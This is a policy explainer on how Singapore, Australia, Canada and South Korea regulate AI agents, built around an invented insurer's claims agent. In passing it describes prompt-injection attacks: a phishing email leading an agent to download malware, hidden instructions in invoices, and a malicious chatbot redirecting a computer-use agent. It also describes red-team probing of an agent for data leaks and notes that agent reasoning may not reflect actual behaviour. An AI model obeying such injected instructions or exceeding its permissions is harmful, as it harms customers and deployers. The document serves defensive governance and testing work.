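# How Middle Powers Without Frontier AI Developers Govern AI Agents in Use

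## AI agents, and which part of them an importing country can regulate

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan a series of steps and carry them out through other software, with limited direction from a person. It can send a payment, change a customer's record or book a repair. Insurers and banks in Australia and Singapore already use agents in their daily work. The models in these agents mostly come from a few companies in the United States and China, known as frontier developers, that train today's most capable general-purpose models (frontier models).

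Australia, Canada, Singapore and South Korea have no frontier AI developers. Their governments have little influence over how frontier developers train models, but they have ample authority over the insurers, banks and ministries that use agents. How useful that authority is depends on which parts of an agent it lets them regulate.

### From chatbot to agent

Definitions of an agent vary. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) for organisations that deploy agents. The framework starts from features that most agents share: some independence in planning, deciding and acting, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set.

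A chatbot may run on the same model as an agent, but it only produces text. If someone asks whether an insurance policy covers a burst pipe, the chatbot answers and a person decides what to do. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents, distinguishes the two by how they cause harm. A chatbot often does damage through a user who acts on its output, whereas an agent can do it directly. An agent that gets the burst pipe question wrong could make a wrong payment.

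An agent consists of a model and a good deal of ordinary software. Instructions in plain language set out the agent's role and limits. Tools let the agent search a database, write to a file or move money, and permissions determine which tools it may use and on what data. Memory holds information from earlier steps or cases. IMDA also counts controls on the agent, including human approvals, and logs of its actions as components.

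These parts work in a loop. The software sends the model its instructions, the task material and a list of available tools, and the model returns text. If that text names a tool and the inputs for it, the software runs the tool and adds the result to what the model receives next. The loop repeats until the task is complete or a control stops it. The model only produces text, which other software acts on, so an agent without a payment tool cannot pay anyone, whatever its model learned in training. The exception is the computer-use agent, which can do nearly anything a person could do at the same screen because its main tool is a whole computer and browser.

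IMDA distinguishes the range of actions an agent can take, which depends on its tools and permissions, from its autonomy, which depends on its instructions and on how much people are involved. Human involvement ranges from approving every action to only observing or auditing the record afterwards. An intermediate option is the human checkpoint, where the agent must stop until a person approves its next action, such as a payment above a set amount.

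All this software surrounds the model without changing it. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, warns that agents inherit the weaknesses of the language model at their core. One of these is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will process. A phishing email, for example, can lead an email-monitoring agent to download malware. How much damage such an attack does depends on the agent's permissions.

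### An invented insurer

Suppose an insurer sells home and contents policies in one of these countries, under a licence from the financial supervisor. Customers file claims online, with photographs and invoices. The insurer's agent reads each claim, looks up the policy and the customer's records (address, bank details, past claims) and works out whether the policy covers the loss. It pays claims of up to 500 dollars without human approval. It sends larger claims, and any it would reject, to a human claims handler.

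An American frontier developer trained the model. A foreign cloud company runs it on servers abroad, so customers' data leaves the country with each request. A software vendor supplied the platform that links the model to the insurer's records and payment system. The insurer wrote the instructions, chose the tools, set the 500-dollar limit and keeps the logs. It has never seen the training data, and it cannot inspect or alter the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine what the model produces.

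Real insurers come close to this. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* describes a group of agents that handle food-spoilage claims in Australia, a common small claim after storms. For claims under 500 Australian dollars, processing time fell from about seven days to less than one, and possible rejections go to experienced handlers. A person does the final review, according to Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*, whereas the invented insurer makes small payments without review. iTnews' *Suncorp to have AI agents in insurance claims process* reported that Suncorp, an Australian competitor, was preparing five agents for parts of its claims process. Suncorp had built a library of about 100 controls and a central platform to collect the agents' logs, and it wanted a person to review every rejected claim.

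### Who can change what

The developer, the company that trains the model, can change the most about an agent. It selects the training data, tunes the model's behaviour, and decides when to replace or withdraw a version. Its home government can also intervene in these decisions. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), a US export-control directive in June 2026 required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users until the government lifted the controls. A foreign insurer whose agent ran on one of them would have had to switch models or stop using the agent.

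The cloud company decides where the model runs, who may access it and what records to keep of the traffic. It usually does not change the model's weights. The software vendor has more influence over the agent's conduct, because it decides which models and tools its platform supports and whether human approval is on by default. Staufer and colleagues examined one such platform, HubSpot's Breeze, which runs only on OpenAI's models and selects among them automatically. Approval is on by default, but a business customer can set up agents that start on a trigger and act without approval. Staufer and colleagues describe the result as a joint product, with HubSpot unable to foresee every use and the customer unable to inspect the model.

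A deployer is an organisation, such as the insurer, that uses an AI system in its own work or offers it to customers. The insurer can rewrite the agent's instructions, remove a tool, lower the payment limit, add a checkpoint or switch the agent off. IMDA holds deployers accountable for what their agents do, and advises them to look for another product or narrow the agent's task if a supplier offers weak security or poor logging. There is disagreement over how far deployers can meet this responsibility when they cannot inspect the model.

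IMDA's version of the chain ends with the end user, who may be an employee or a customer. The person most affected may be neither. For example, a neighbour waiting for the insurer to pay for a damaged fence may never deal with the agent. That person cannot change the system and can only complain, ask for a review or go to a regulator.

Few developers supply the models at the top of this chain. Almost all of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues documented relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families, and only American and Chinese developers ran models of their own. The agent vendors are spread across slightly more countries, including Germany (SAP and n8n) and Norway (Opera). The index describes the market at the end of 2025. It favours large, general-purpose products, so it probably undercounts the smaller vendors that a middle power could regulate at home.

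For a legislator, the main distinction in this chain is between a model and a system, which is the model together with the components needed to operate it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) explains that a duty attached to a model falls on its developer, while a duty attached to a system can reach the deployer or the firm that assembled it. In the insurer's case, national law can cap the payments, require a checkpoint, demand logs or forbid the use outright, but it cannot directly make the model less prone to prompt injection.

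The insurer could shorten the chain by running an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer publishes for anyone to download. Brookings notes that Chinese open-weight models close to the frontier cost very little to obtain. The insurer could host the model in its own country, where no foreign company could update it or cut it off, and train it further on its own data. But the original training, which gives the model much of its ability, would still have taken place abroad.

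### Middle powers and the point of training

Scholars of international relations disagree about what makes a country a middle power. Common criteria include military strength, regional influence and conduct in international bodies. Schwab and colleagues define a middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but whose market, regional influence or rule-making gives it some ability to shape how organisations use models and what developers must demonstrate. Wealth is not a criterion, and their twenty jurisdictions include Kenya and Nigeria as well as Japan, Germany and the European Union as a whole.

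A country belongs to the group without frontier developers if, according to published outside estimates, no developer headquartered there had trained a frontier model by 30 July 2026. The definition of a frontier model comes from California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 statute that sets the threshold at more than 10²⁶ operations of training computation.

Canada and France are borderline cases. Canada's Cohere and France's Mistral train and release general-purpose models, but below the frontier threshold. Ottawa could regulate how Cohere trains its models, and French and EU law already reaches Mistral. That authority does little to help either country regulate an agent that an insurer in Toronto or Lyon runs on an American model. Mistral is also only partly independent. Brookings points to its growing reliance on Nvidia for chips and on Microsoft for financing and customers.

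South Korea has gone further in building its own models. It produced eight notable models in 2025, compared with 35 from China and 59 from the United States, according to Korean science ministry figures cited by Brookings and based on a list kept by the research group Epoch AI. The Korean models do not match the best American and Chinese ones. But when a Korean insurer chooses a domestic model for its agent, the developer is under Korean law from the first day of training, so South Korea does not face the usual problem of an importing country with that agent.

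The United Kingdom is the hardest case because Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, has its headquarters in London. Schwab and colleagues still count the country as a middle power, which makes sense only if a developer is considered to be based where its parent company is, in this case Alphabet in California. British law does apply to the people and offices in London, so the United Kingdom's lack of control over training is partly a result of political choice as well as position. Its AI Security Institute, a public body that tests advanced models, works with developers by agreement.

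The threshold is rough because it measures the computation used to train a model, not what the model can do. One large training run could also take a country out of the group.

Position is still a good guide to what a government can regulate, because training determines so much of what a model can do. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual imagery of children: training data and safety tuning determine whether a model can generate it, and the material may then appear wherever the model is available. To intervene during training, a regulator would need authority over the company, such as the power to withdraw a licence, inspect premises or halt a training run. A middle power has no such authority over a laboratory in California or Beijing. The regulator can contact a local sales office, but the training decisions have already been made by the time the model arrives. The government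 can still attach conditions to the model's sale or use, and South Korea and the EU have written duties that depend partly on a compute threshold. Such conditions might influence how a developer trains its next model, but that influence is much less certain than direct authority over training.

### Statute, regulation and two kinds of guidance

What a government can demand of the insurer depends also on the legal form of the demand. Take a single requirement, that an agent stop for human approval before any payment above 500 dollars. If the legislature puts it in a statute, it binds the insurer, and a regulator or court can enforce it. A regulation binds as well, but a minister or agency makes it, under powers that a statute grants, and can revise the figure without a new act of parliament. In Singapore's financial sector, breach of such a regulation is a criminal offence, according to a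 law firm's guide, Baker McKenzie's *What are the main sources of regulatory laws in your jurisdiction?*

The same requirement could appear in supervisory guidance, a regulator's statement of what it expects from firms it already licenses. According to Baker McKenzie's *Consequences of regulatory breach*, a firm that departs from the guidelines of the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial supervisor, commits no offence and faces no civil penalty. But its record of following them affects how risky the Authority judges it to be, and the Authority can order it to take further measures. Schwab and colleagues attribute the force of such guidance to the firm's relationship with its supervisor, since the firm is already on the supervisor's register and can expect the subject to come up at the next meeting. An expert who reviewed their findings on the United Arab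 Emirates said that a licensed institution that ignores the central bank's guidance on AI puts its licence at risk.

Voluntary guidance has no such relationship behind it. IMDA's framework also recommends checkpoints for payments, but an insurer that ignored the recommendation would face no penalty under the framework itself. Most of what middle powers have written is not binding law. Schwab and colleagues found that 22 percent of the provisions they mapped were binding. Nonbinding guidance can still put pressure on companies, however. A Japanese expert told them that companies in Japan take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey", and that the pressure comes through bidding and procurement.

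Middle powers have combined these forms into four approaches to agents: voluntary guidance, a general AI statute, laws against particular harms or uses, and supervision by sector regulators, such as those for banking and insurance. The merits of each depend on three disputed questions: how much of an agent's safety a deployer can control, whether importing countries can get developers to do something about safety that they would not otherwise have done, and which of the approaches, if any, has measurably changed what companies do.

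## Voluntary guidance in Singapore and Australia

Singapore and Australia rely mainly on voluntary guidance to govern the agents that firms use. Singapore has done so from the start. Australia proposed ten binding requirements in 2024 and dropped them in December 2025. Supporters of guidance argue that agents change faster than statutes, that firms stay liable under existing law, and that an agency can revise its advice within months.

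### The case for guidance

Members of Singapore's parliament have asked the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) several times whether it will regulate agents. MDDI (2025) answered that many of the risks extend older ones, so existing laws and guidelines apply. MDDI (2026) gave examples in July 2026: an employer that uses AI to choose staff must comply with the forthcoming Workplace Fairness Act, and the police can use the Online Criminal Harms Act against scams run with AI. The ministry promised to act where the law falls short, as it had done when parliament banned certain manipulated images of election candidates.

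The ministry also argues that nobody yet knows enough to write good rules. In July 2026 the minister, Josephine Teo, said that the errors and safety issues of agents are "honestly not completely well understood" (Young, 2026, *Risks of autonomous AI agents not yet fully understood*). On this view, firms try out guidelines, and regulators learn from the results before deciding whether to impose binding rules.

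Guidance can change faster than most statutes. IMDA published the first version of its agent framework on 22 January 2026. It released version 1.5 on 20 May, with changes based on feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated the framework again on 5 June.

The Tech for Good Institute's *Assurance as Infrastructure* adds that firms can earn trust by showing how they tested and governed their systems, and that this trust can partly substitute for a general AI statute. This approach depends on firms producing such evidence when no law requires it.

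The claim about liability is the most doubtful of these. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) summarises discussions among more than 20 lawyers, academics and officials about who pays when an agent causes harm. Most thought contract law and negligence could deal with many cases, but they expected claimants to struggle to prove which of several companies caused the error and that the company had been careless. The facts may be too costly to establish, or trade secrecy may keep them hidden. The group was also unsure who should bear the loss when every company took sensible precautions and the agent still did something nobody foresaw.

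A policyholder of the hypothetical insurer is in a fairly good position, because the policy is a contract and the insurer owes the money whichever supplier caused the mistake. The neighbour with the damaged fence has no contract with any company in the chain and would normally have to prove negligence. The group considered strict liability, which would let people like the neighbour claim without having to prove who was at fault. However, some companies might face liability without clear limits, and others might take less care.

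The government accepts part of this criticism. The Business Times' *Singapore unveils new framework to rein in risks of autonomous AI agents* (2026) reported that Teo thought it was too early to decide who is liable for an agent's errors, though consumer protection law still applied. In May, MDDI told parliament that courts could apply tort and contract law, and that the ministry was studying whether gaps remained.

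### Singapore's four dimensions

IMDA divides its advice into four "dimensions", which a firm should work through repeatedly as it learns how its agent behaves.

The first is to assess and limit the risks before building anything. IMDA separates the severity of a failure from its likelihood. Severity depends on how much error the task tolerates, what sensitive data the agent can read, whether it can change records, and whether anyone can undo its actions. Likelihood rises with the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task and exposure to outside material such as web pages. Some tasks turn out to suit ordinary software with fixed rules better than an agent.

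If the firm goes ahead, it should give the agent only the tools and data that the task requires, and it should have a way to take the agent offline. Each agent should have its own verifiable identity, tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent, so that the firm can trace what it did. An agent that works for an employee should not have more access than the employee has. Some risk will remain, and the firm must decide whether to accept it.

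The second dimension is human accountability. IMDA suggests dividing responsibility among senior managers, product teams, security teams and users, and setting outside suppliers' duties by contract. It recommends human checkpoints for high-stakes or irreversible actions and for unusual behaviour. A checkpoint can fail if the reviewer approves everything, which becomes more likely when an agent has been reliable for months. IMDA therefore advises firms to keep approval requests short, and to track how often reviewers overrule the agent and how long they take to decide. If no reviewer is available, the system should refuse the action.

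The third dimension is technical controls, where IMDA distinguishes between instructions and structural limits. A firm can tell an agent in its prompt never to use a certain tool, or it can configure the software so that the agent cannot call that tool. IMDA prefers structural limits, especially for riskier actions, because a model may not follow an instruction. It accepts that some risks, such as harmful content, are too varied for fixed rules, and that another model may detect them better.

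Before release, the firm should test whether the agent completes its task, follows company procedures, calls the right tools with the right inputs and handles errors. The agent can behave differently on the same input, so each test needs several runs. After release, IMDA recommends a gradual rollout, continuous monitoring and logs that nobody can delete.

The last dimension concerns the people who use the agent. Customers should learn at the start that they are dealing with an agent, what it may do and whom to contact if it goes wrong. Employees who work with agents also need training in how agents fail. IMDA warns that staff may lose basic skills as agents take over entry-level work, and that a firm may be unable to do the job manually when the agent breaks down.

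### Version 1.5 and two of its cases

Version 1.5 kept the four dimensions and added detail, much of it about complex systems. IMDA now discusses the risks of several agents working together, such as one agent offering refunds to settle complaints while another blocks them to protect revenue. It also added system complexity and reliance on outside suppliers as risk factors. The advice on overrule rates and response times is new, as is a recommendation to review changes, such as a model update, in proportion to their risk.

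The new version has more than a dozen case studies. One is about Dayos, a Singapore company that sells business automation and replaced its own IT helpdesk software with an agent. Before launch, it scored each type of request on three questions: how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The scores produced three tiers:

| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
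|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act once the user confirms, with an audit of a sample every two weeks |
| 2 | 30% | Failed connections, corrections to accounts | Diagnose and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 3 | 10% | Security changes, releases of live software | Nothing |

Dayos retired the old software in 45 days and saves 121,000 dollars a year in licence fees. The case study describes a reasonable method but gives no error rate, so readers cannot tell how well it works. The first tier is also questionable because Dayos treats access requests as fully reversible. If the agent gives the wrong person access to a file, withdrawing the access does not undo what that person has read.

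Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that lists the employee records the agent may use, the rules for expense claims and a limit on the total bank transfer. Salaries and bank details stay inside a secure area of the hardware. The agent works with reference codes, so an attacker who takes control of it cannot extract a salary or an account number from the data it holds. The hardware checks every action against the credential, blocks anything outside it and records the attempt.

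This is the kind of structural limit IMDA prefers. It contains the damage but does not improve the agent's judgement. If the agent accepts a false expense claim within the caps, the payment still goes through. Terminal 3 also sells privacy infrastructure, and the case study describes the design but reports no test of it.

### The framework applied to the insurer

The hypothetical insurer's agent has several of IMDA's risk factors. It moves money, reads bank details, relies on outside suppliers, and processes photographs and invoices from strangers, which could contain hidden instructions.

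IMDA's advice is ambiguous about small payments like the insurer's. Its framework lists payments among the irreversible actions that call for human approval, but elsewhere it describes an arrangement like the insurer's, in which a person approves only payments above a set amount. MDDI took the stricter line in May 2026, when it told parliament that firms should not allow high-stakes or irreversible actions without human review. On that reading, the insurer should have a person approve even a 40-dollar claim for spoiled food, while on the looser reading it can skip approval if it judges that it could absorb or recover a mistaken payment of that size.

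Under either reading, the 500-dollar limit belongs in the payment software, where the agent cannot override it. A limit on each payment is not enough, because an attacker who finds an invoice that fools the agent can send it a hundred times with different names. The insurer could add a daily limit like the one in Terminal 3's credential, and allow payments only to accounts already on file.

The insurer's claims handlers review every rejection the agent proposes. If they almost never overrule the agent, they may have stopped reading the files, or the agent may usually be right. To find out which, the insurer would need someone else to decide a sample of finished cases again.

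The insurer should include invoices with hidden instructions in its tests and repeat the tests when the developer updates the model. To do this, it would have to negotiate advance notice of updates with its software vendor. It could start with one simple type of claim, as Allianz did with spoiled food. Handlers should also keep processing some small claims by hand, since the suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026 showed that a foreign model can suddenly become unavailable.

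The insurer could do all of this, and a careful one would probably do much of it anyway. Because the framework is voluntary, an insurer could also ignore all of it, although Singapore's financial supervisor has separate expectations of the insurers it licenses. In either case the framework does little for the neighbour, who is not a user, because its fourth dimension is about users.

### Testing tools and the assurance sandbox

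Firms in Singapore must judge their own agents, and IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) is a voluntary manual to help them do so. It covers five risks: false statements, biased decisions, undesirable content, leaks of sensitive data and attacks through prompts. A firm first selects the relevant risks and sets a pass mark for each. It then tests the application's output and, if the results are poor, its components, such as input and output filters. Finally, it decides whether the application is ready.

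IMDA sets no universal pass mark, because a tool for medical diagnosis must be more accurate than one that answers general enquiries. That is sensible, but it means two insurers can hold their systems to different standards and both say the systems passed.

The January edition covered applications that generate text and left agents for later. IMDA launched a kit for agents on 14 October 2026, after reports of agents acting in unintended ways. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) reports that the kit checks which tools an agent used, what data it accessed and what decisions it made. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reported that an accreditation scheme for companies that test AI was announced the same day. Accreditation could help insurers tell good testers from bad ones.

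IMDA set up the AI Verify Foundation to promote AI testing, and also runs a programme with it that brings deployers and testers together. According to the foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox*, a deployer applies, meets suitable testing firms and agrees terms with one of them. The deployer and the firm then have three months to finish the tests and write a case study, which the organisers publish.

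One participant was City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company with an internal agent that answers questions about the business. The testing firm, Knovel Engineering, checked whether employees could get information they had no right to see. It logged in with restricted accounts and asked indirectly about forbidden subjects, for example by having a user from the property side ask about a hotel's revenue. It also gave the agent partly correct versions of its own hidden instructions to see whether it would correct them.

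By May 2026 the sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). These deployers volunteered and chose their own testers, so they are probably more careful than most. The tests have also mainly covered simpler systems. The foundation describes only two of the 13 latest projects as using agents, one for hiring and one for accounting.

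In a separate trial, Google and three Singapore government agencies tested agents more directly by trying computer-use agents on possible public-sector tasks. They began in August 2025 and published the outcome on 20 May 2026, according to Rajah & Tann's *AI Agents Sandbox* (2026). IMDA's account of the trial says that the agent often included unnecessary personal details when it filled in applications for social assistance. When it tested other chatbots for safety, a malicious chatbot could sometimes send it to an arbitrary web address. The testers could trace some of these errors because they had logged the agent's reasoning at each step. IMDA cautions elsewhere in the framework that such reasoning may not faithfully explain what an agent does.

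### Pressure for binding rules in Singapore

In May 2026 Sylvia Lim, an opposition member of parliament, asked what would lead the government to turn the framework into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors. MDDI replied that uses and safeguards were still evolving, and named no trigger. In July it offered general criteria, such as the kind of harm and whether existing measures were working. When another member asked in August about mandatory requirements for high-consequence agents, MDDI referred him to the July reply.

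If the government specifies too early what result would end the trial of its guidance, it could choose the wrong one. But if it specifies none, it can call the guidance a trial for as long as it likes, and nobody outside government can say what result would end it.

The government's tone changed somewhat in the autumn, though its framework for firms remained voluntary. CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) reported on 6 October that ministers were considering further protection as systems became more autonomous. A month later, Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state, told parliament that Singapore was developing safeguards and standards with industry, regulators and foreign partners, according to AsiaOne's *'Who answers for AI agents?'* (2026). AsiaOne's *Thinking of using a personal AI agent?* (2026) covered advice that the government issued on 6 November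 for people who use personal agents such as OpenClaw.

### Australia's retreat from mandatory guardrails

Australia came closer to binding rules. In September 2024 its government published a Voluntary AI Safety Standard with ten guardrails, including risk management, testing, human control, record-keeping and a way for people to challenge decisions. At the same time, it proposed ten mandatory guardrails for developers and deployers of AI in high-risk settings, and for developers of general-purpose models. Nine were essentially the same as the voluntary ones, but the tenth replaced consulting the people affected with a conformity assessment, a formal check that the organisation had complied with the other guardrails.

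The National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025) condensed the ten voluntary guardrails into six practices and addressed developers as well as deployers. Organisations should decide who is accountable, understand impacts, manage risks, share essential information, test and monitor, and maintain human control. The practices apply to all kinds of AI, whereas IMDA wrote its framework for agents. When the guidance came out in October 2025, the mandatory guardrails were still pending and the government was promising a national AI plan by the end of the year, according to *AI guidance refresh as industry awaits national plan* (2025).

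The National AI Plan, published in December 2025, dropped the mandatory proposal. Under the plan, the government would rely on existing laws, leave regulators to deal with AI in their own fields and set up an AI safety institute. A July 2026 copy of the National AI Centre's guidance has the same six practices.

The Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, had argued for this course in its August 2025 interim report, *Harnessing data and digital technology*. It estimated that AI could add more than A$116 billion to the economy over a decade, and worried that badly designed rules would delay those gains. In its view, most harms from AI are familiar harms caused by new means. It therefore recommended that regulators first look for gaps in existing law and fix them, if possible, with rules that apply to any technology. It said that AI-specific rules should be a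 last resort, and that the government should pause the mandatory guardrails until this search was complete.

Ed Husic, who had proposed the guardrails as industry minister, wanted a single AI act instead. Critics like him doubt that a government can keep up by amending one law after another. The 2024 proposal also argued that high-risk AI needs duties that prevent harm, whereas existing laws mostly provide remedies afterward.

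The commission is right that wrongly rejected insurance claims are not new, and that insurance and consumer law already deal with them. But checking only whether a law applies can miss other problems. The Singapore lawyers found that the law often applied, but that claimants would still struggle to prove their case. Logs would help them, yet for most firms, both countries leave keeping logs of AI agents to voluntary guidance. A firm that keeps poor records may be harder to sue. A narrow duty to keep records would address this without a full AI act.

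### Rules for governments' own agents

Governments have been more willing to set binding rules for their own departments, which they can do without a new statute. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, applies to federal systems that make administrative decisions about people or help officials make them. It predates today's agents but would cover one that assessed benefit applications.

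A department must first complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system on one of four levels. The effects on people range from small, brief and reversible at the lowest level to very serious and permanent at the highest. The requirements for outside review, explanation and human involvement increase with the level, and at the top two levels a person must make the final decision. IMDA similarly recommends that firms add more checks where mistakes are severe or irreversible, but Canadian departments are required to follow the directive. The directive is narrower, however, because it covers only decisions about people. It does not cover an agent that only writes software for a department, even though that agent could delete a database.

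Australia's Digital Transformation Agency sets AI policy for federal agencies. The second version of that policy, which took effect in December 2025, requires agencies to name people who are accountable for their uses of AI. The Digital Transformation Agency has also supplemented its rules with an addendum on AI agents. For companies, Australia recommends accountability but does not require it.

GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, introduced two coding agents in October 2025 for its own staff only. The agents could work only on less critical systems and could not connect to outside tools through the usual protocol. GovTech used this first phase to build central logging and a list of approved connections, then began extending access to other agencies. It also found that constant approval requests wore people out, so it let the agents run some commands without approval in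 a sealed-off environment. A private firm could copy this sequence, although most firms have less in-house expertise than GovTech.

### Canada's voluntary code

The guidance in Singapore and Australia is mainly for organisations that use AI. In September 2023 Canada introduced a voluntary code for advanced generative AI that was aimed at developers as well. Signatories promise to assess risks, test their systems, guard against attacks, publish information about capabilities and limits, and monitor for harm after release. The code assigns some of these tasks to developers and others to the firms that manage a system in operation.

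Cohere, BlackBerry and Telus signed Canada's code, but the major American frontier developers never did. Critics see their absence as the code's main failure because these companies train the most capable models.

The objection is weaker against the part of the code for firms that operate AI systems. Telus can monitor its own customer service agent whether or not OpenAI signs. Frontier developers that don't sign may still run similar tests for their own reasons, but Canada has no promise to hold them to if they stop.

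The Canadian government intended the code as a stopgap until parliament passed the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which would have made some of these duties binding. The bill died in January 2025 when parliament was prorogued.

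## A general AI statute in South Korea

*Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) traces "high-impact AI", the central category of South Korea's AI Basic Act, to the Canadian bill. Parliament passed the Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. It applies to AI in nearly every sector and to both Korean and foreign suppliers.

### The case for a general law

Supporters of a general statute want binding duties for companies, whereas Singapore's advice on checkpoints is voluntary. A statute can also cover firms that no sector regulator supervises. A bank and a recruitment agency may both use agents to judge people, for example, but only the bank has a financial supervisor. A statute can also set conditions for foreign suppliers. The Korean Act covers conduct abroad that affects Korean users or the Korean market.

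Much of the pressure for strict rules came from civic groups, which wanted a law like the EU's, with bans on some uses of AI. Recent scandals had also shown the risks. *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026) describes a chatbot that its maker suspended in 2021 over abusive language, within two weeks of launch, and a 2024 scandal over sexual deepfakes, mostly of underage girls. Parliament gave the groups part of what they wanted by removing a clause that would have let companies launch products first and face regulation later, but it did not ban any uses of AI.

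Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, thinks a general statute was the wrong choice because the harms of AI differ between fields, so uniform duties fit some badly and duplicate existing rules in others. A rejected job applicant needs to know the criteria for the decision, while a railway passenger is better served by safety tests and incident logs. Park also suspects that the Ministry of Science and ICT, which grew partly out of a telecommunications regulator, preferred a general law because it extended the ministry's authority. He is a party to this debate, since he advised against copying the EU in 2021 and later helped draft proposals to amend the Act.

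### Operators and users

The Act puts its duties on two kinds of "AI business operators". A developer develops AI and provides it to others. An AI-using operator provides products or services that use a developer's AI. One company can be both. A user is anyone who receives the product or service, and users have no duties.

The science ministry's guidelines mostly treat an insurer or employer that deploys AI as a user rather than an AI-using operator. Park illustrates the effect with a company that develops hiring software, a reseller, an employer that uses the software and a job applicant. Under EU law, the developer and the employer have duties that protect the applicant, while under the Korean guidelines, the developer and the reseller have duties that protect the employer. The applicant is neither an operator nor a user, and most of the Act's protections do not apply to her.

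The ministry read the Act this way to spare companies across the economy new paperwork. According to Park, its guideline excludes firms that use AI internally to develop what their business needs and firms that supply only the results of AI as a product or service.

Lawyers describe the boundary differently. Eichen, in a guide for the privacy association IAPP, counts companies that provide services with off-the-shelf AI as operators, and describes a narrower exclusion for internal experiments, testing and reference. Rhim, in *Understanding South Korea's New AI Law*, warns multinational employers that the Act may cover them if their AI tools materially affect people's rights. Park thinks the Act's wording fits deployers better than resellers, and notes that the guidelines do not bind the courts. For now the ministry's reading matters most because the ministry enforces the Act, but a deployer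 that relies on that reading could lose in court.

### Notice and labels

An operator that provides a product or service using generative or high-impact AI must tell users in advance that it uses AI. The Enforcement Decree, which fills in the Act's details, lets the operator give this notice on the screen, in a manual or in the terms of service. Park doubts that a line in the terms of service counts as the prior notice the Act requires.

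Operators must also label what generative AI produces. A logo or a line of text in the interface is enough if the output stays inside the service, as it does in a chat window. If users can download or share the output, the label must be part of it. That label can be machine-readable, such as file metadata, provided the operator also gives users a visible or audible notice. Deepfakes need a label that people can recognise without special software.

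An operator does not need to give notice when the use of AI is obvious. *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Shin & Kim, adds that an operator is exempt from some or all of the notice and labelling duties when it uses AI only for its own internal business.

### High-impact AI

The Act defines high-impact AI by field and by effect. The system must work in a listed field, and it must be able to affect human life, safety or fundamental rights significantly. The translation in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025) lists these fields:

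- energy supply and drinking water
- health care systems and medical devices
- nuclear materials and facilities
- biometric data in criminal investigations and arrests
- judgments that significantly affect a person's rights and obligations, such as hiring and loan decisions
- transport
- decisions by public bodies that affect the public, such as eligibility for services
- the assessment of pupils, from early childhood to secondary school

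The government can add to the fields that count as high-impact by decree. An operator must check whether its system is high-impact before providing it, and may ask the ministry to confirm its conclusion.

The ministry's guidelines considerably narrow the category of high-impact AI. Eichen explains that in many fields, a system is generally not high-impact if a person with proper authority examines its output and makes the final decision. A reviewer who merely approves whatever the system proposes does not count. For decisions about individuals, the classification also depends on how much the decision changes their rights and whether they can recover from the harm. Jie (2026) reported in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* that the government considered no domestic service high-impact when the Act took effect, but thought highly autonomous cars might be later.

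This test matters for agents because companies often use them to remove human reviewers. A company that lets an agent decide alone is more likely to fall into the high-impact category than one that adds a human checkpoint, so the test gives companies a reason to keep people involved even before they have any high-impact duties. However, the company makes the first judgement about whether its own reviewers are diligent, and it has an interest in concluding that they are.

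If a system is high-impact, its developer and any AI-using operator share five duties. Eichen's account of the guidelines divides them roughly as follows:

| Duty | Developer | AI-using operator |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Find and treat risks in the design, data and training, and pass on the records | Find risks in the particular deployment and update them after incidents and complaints |
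| Explanation | Document how the system works and its training data | Set up and publish a procedure for explaining results to users |
| User protection | Build in error detection, an emergency stop and defences against attack | Test in the real setting, take complaints and offer ways to object or seek compensation |
| Human oversight | Decide when a person should intervene and build the tools for it | Keep the ability to pause, restart or disable the system |
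| Records | Document the measures and keep the documents for five years | Do the same |

Operators must explain results, but only as far as is technically feasible. They must publish the main parts of their plans and the name of the person who supervises the system. An operator that has not materially changed the developer's system can adopt the developer's measures for risk, explanation and user protection, but it remains responsible for its own human oversight and records.

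The Act also requires operators to "endeavor" to assess how a high-impact system affects fundamental rights. Park identifies this as the only regulatory duty that protects everyone affected by a system, not only its users. It is also the weakest duty, because an operator that skips the assessment faces no order or fine. However, public bodies must give priority to products that have been assessed.

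### Large models and suppliers abroad

A separate set of safety duties applies to the most advanced AI. The decree covers a system only if it reaches a threshold of 10²⁶ operations in training, uses state-of-the-art technology, and is capable of broad and serious effects on life, safety or fundamental rights.

The developer of such a system must identify, assess and reduce its risks throughout its life and have a team that responds to safety incidents, which include loss of control over the system. According to Eichen, the developer must report an incident to the ministry within 24 hours of learning of it, describe its initial response within seven days and report on the resolution within 15 days.

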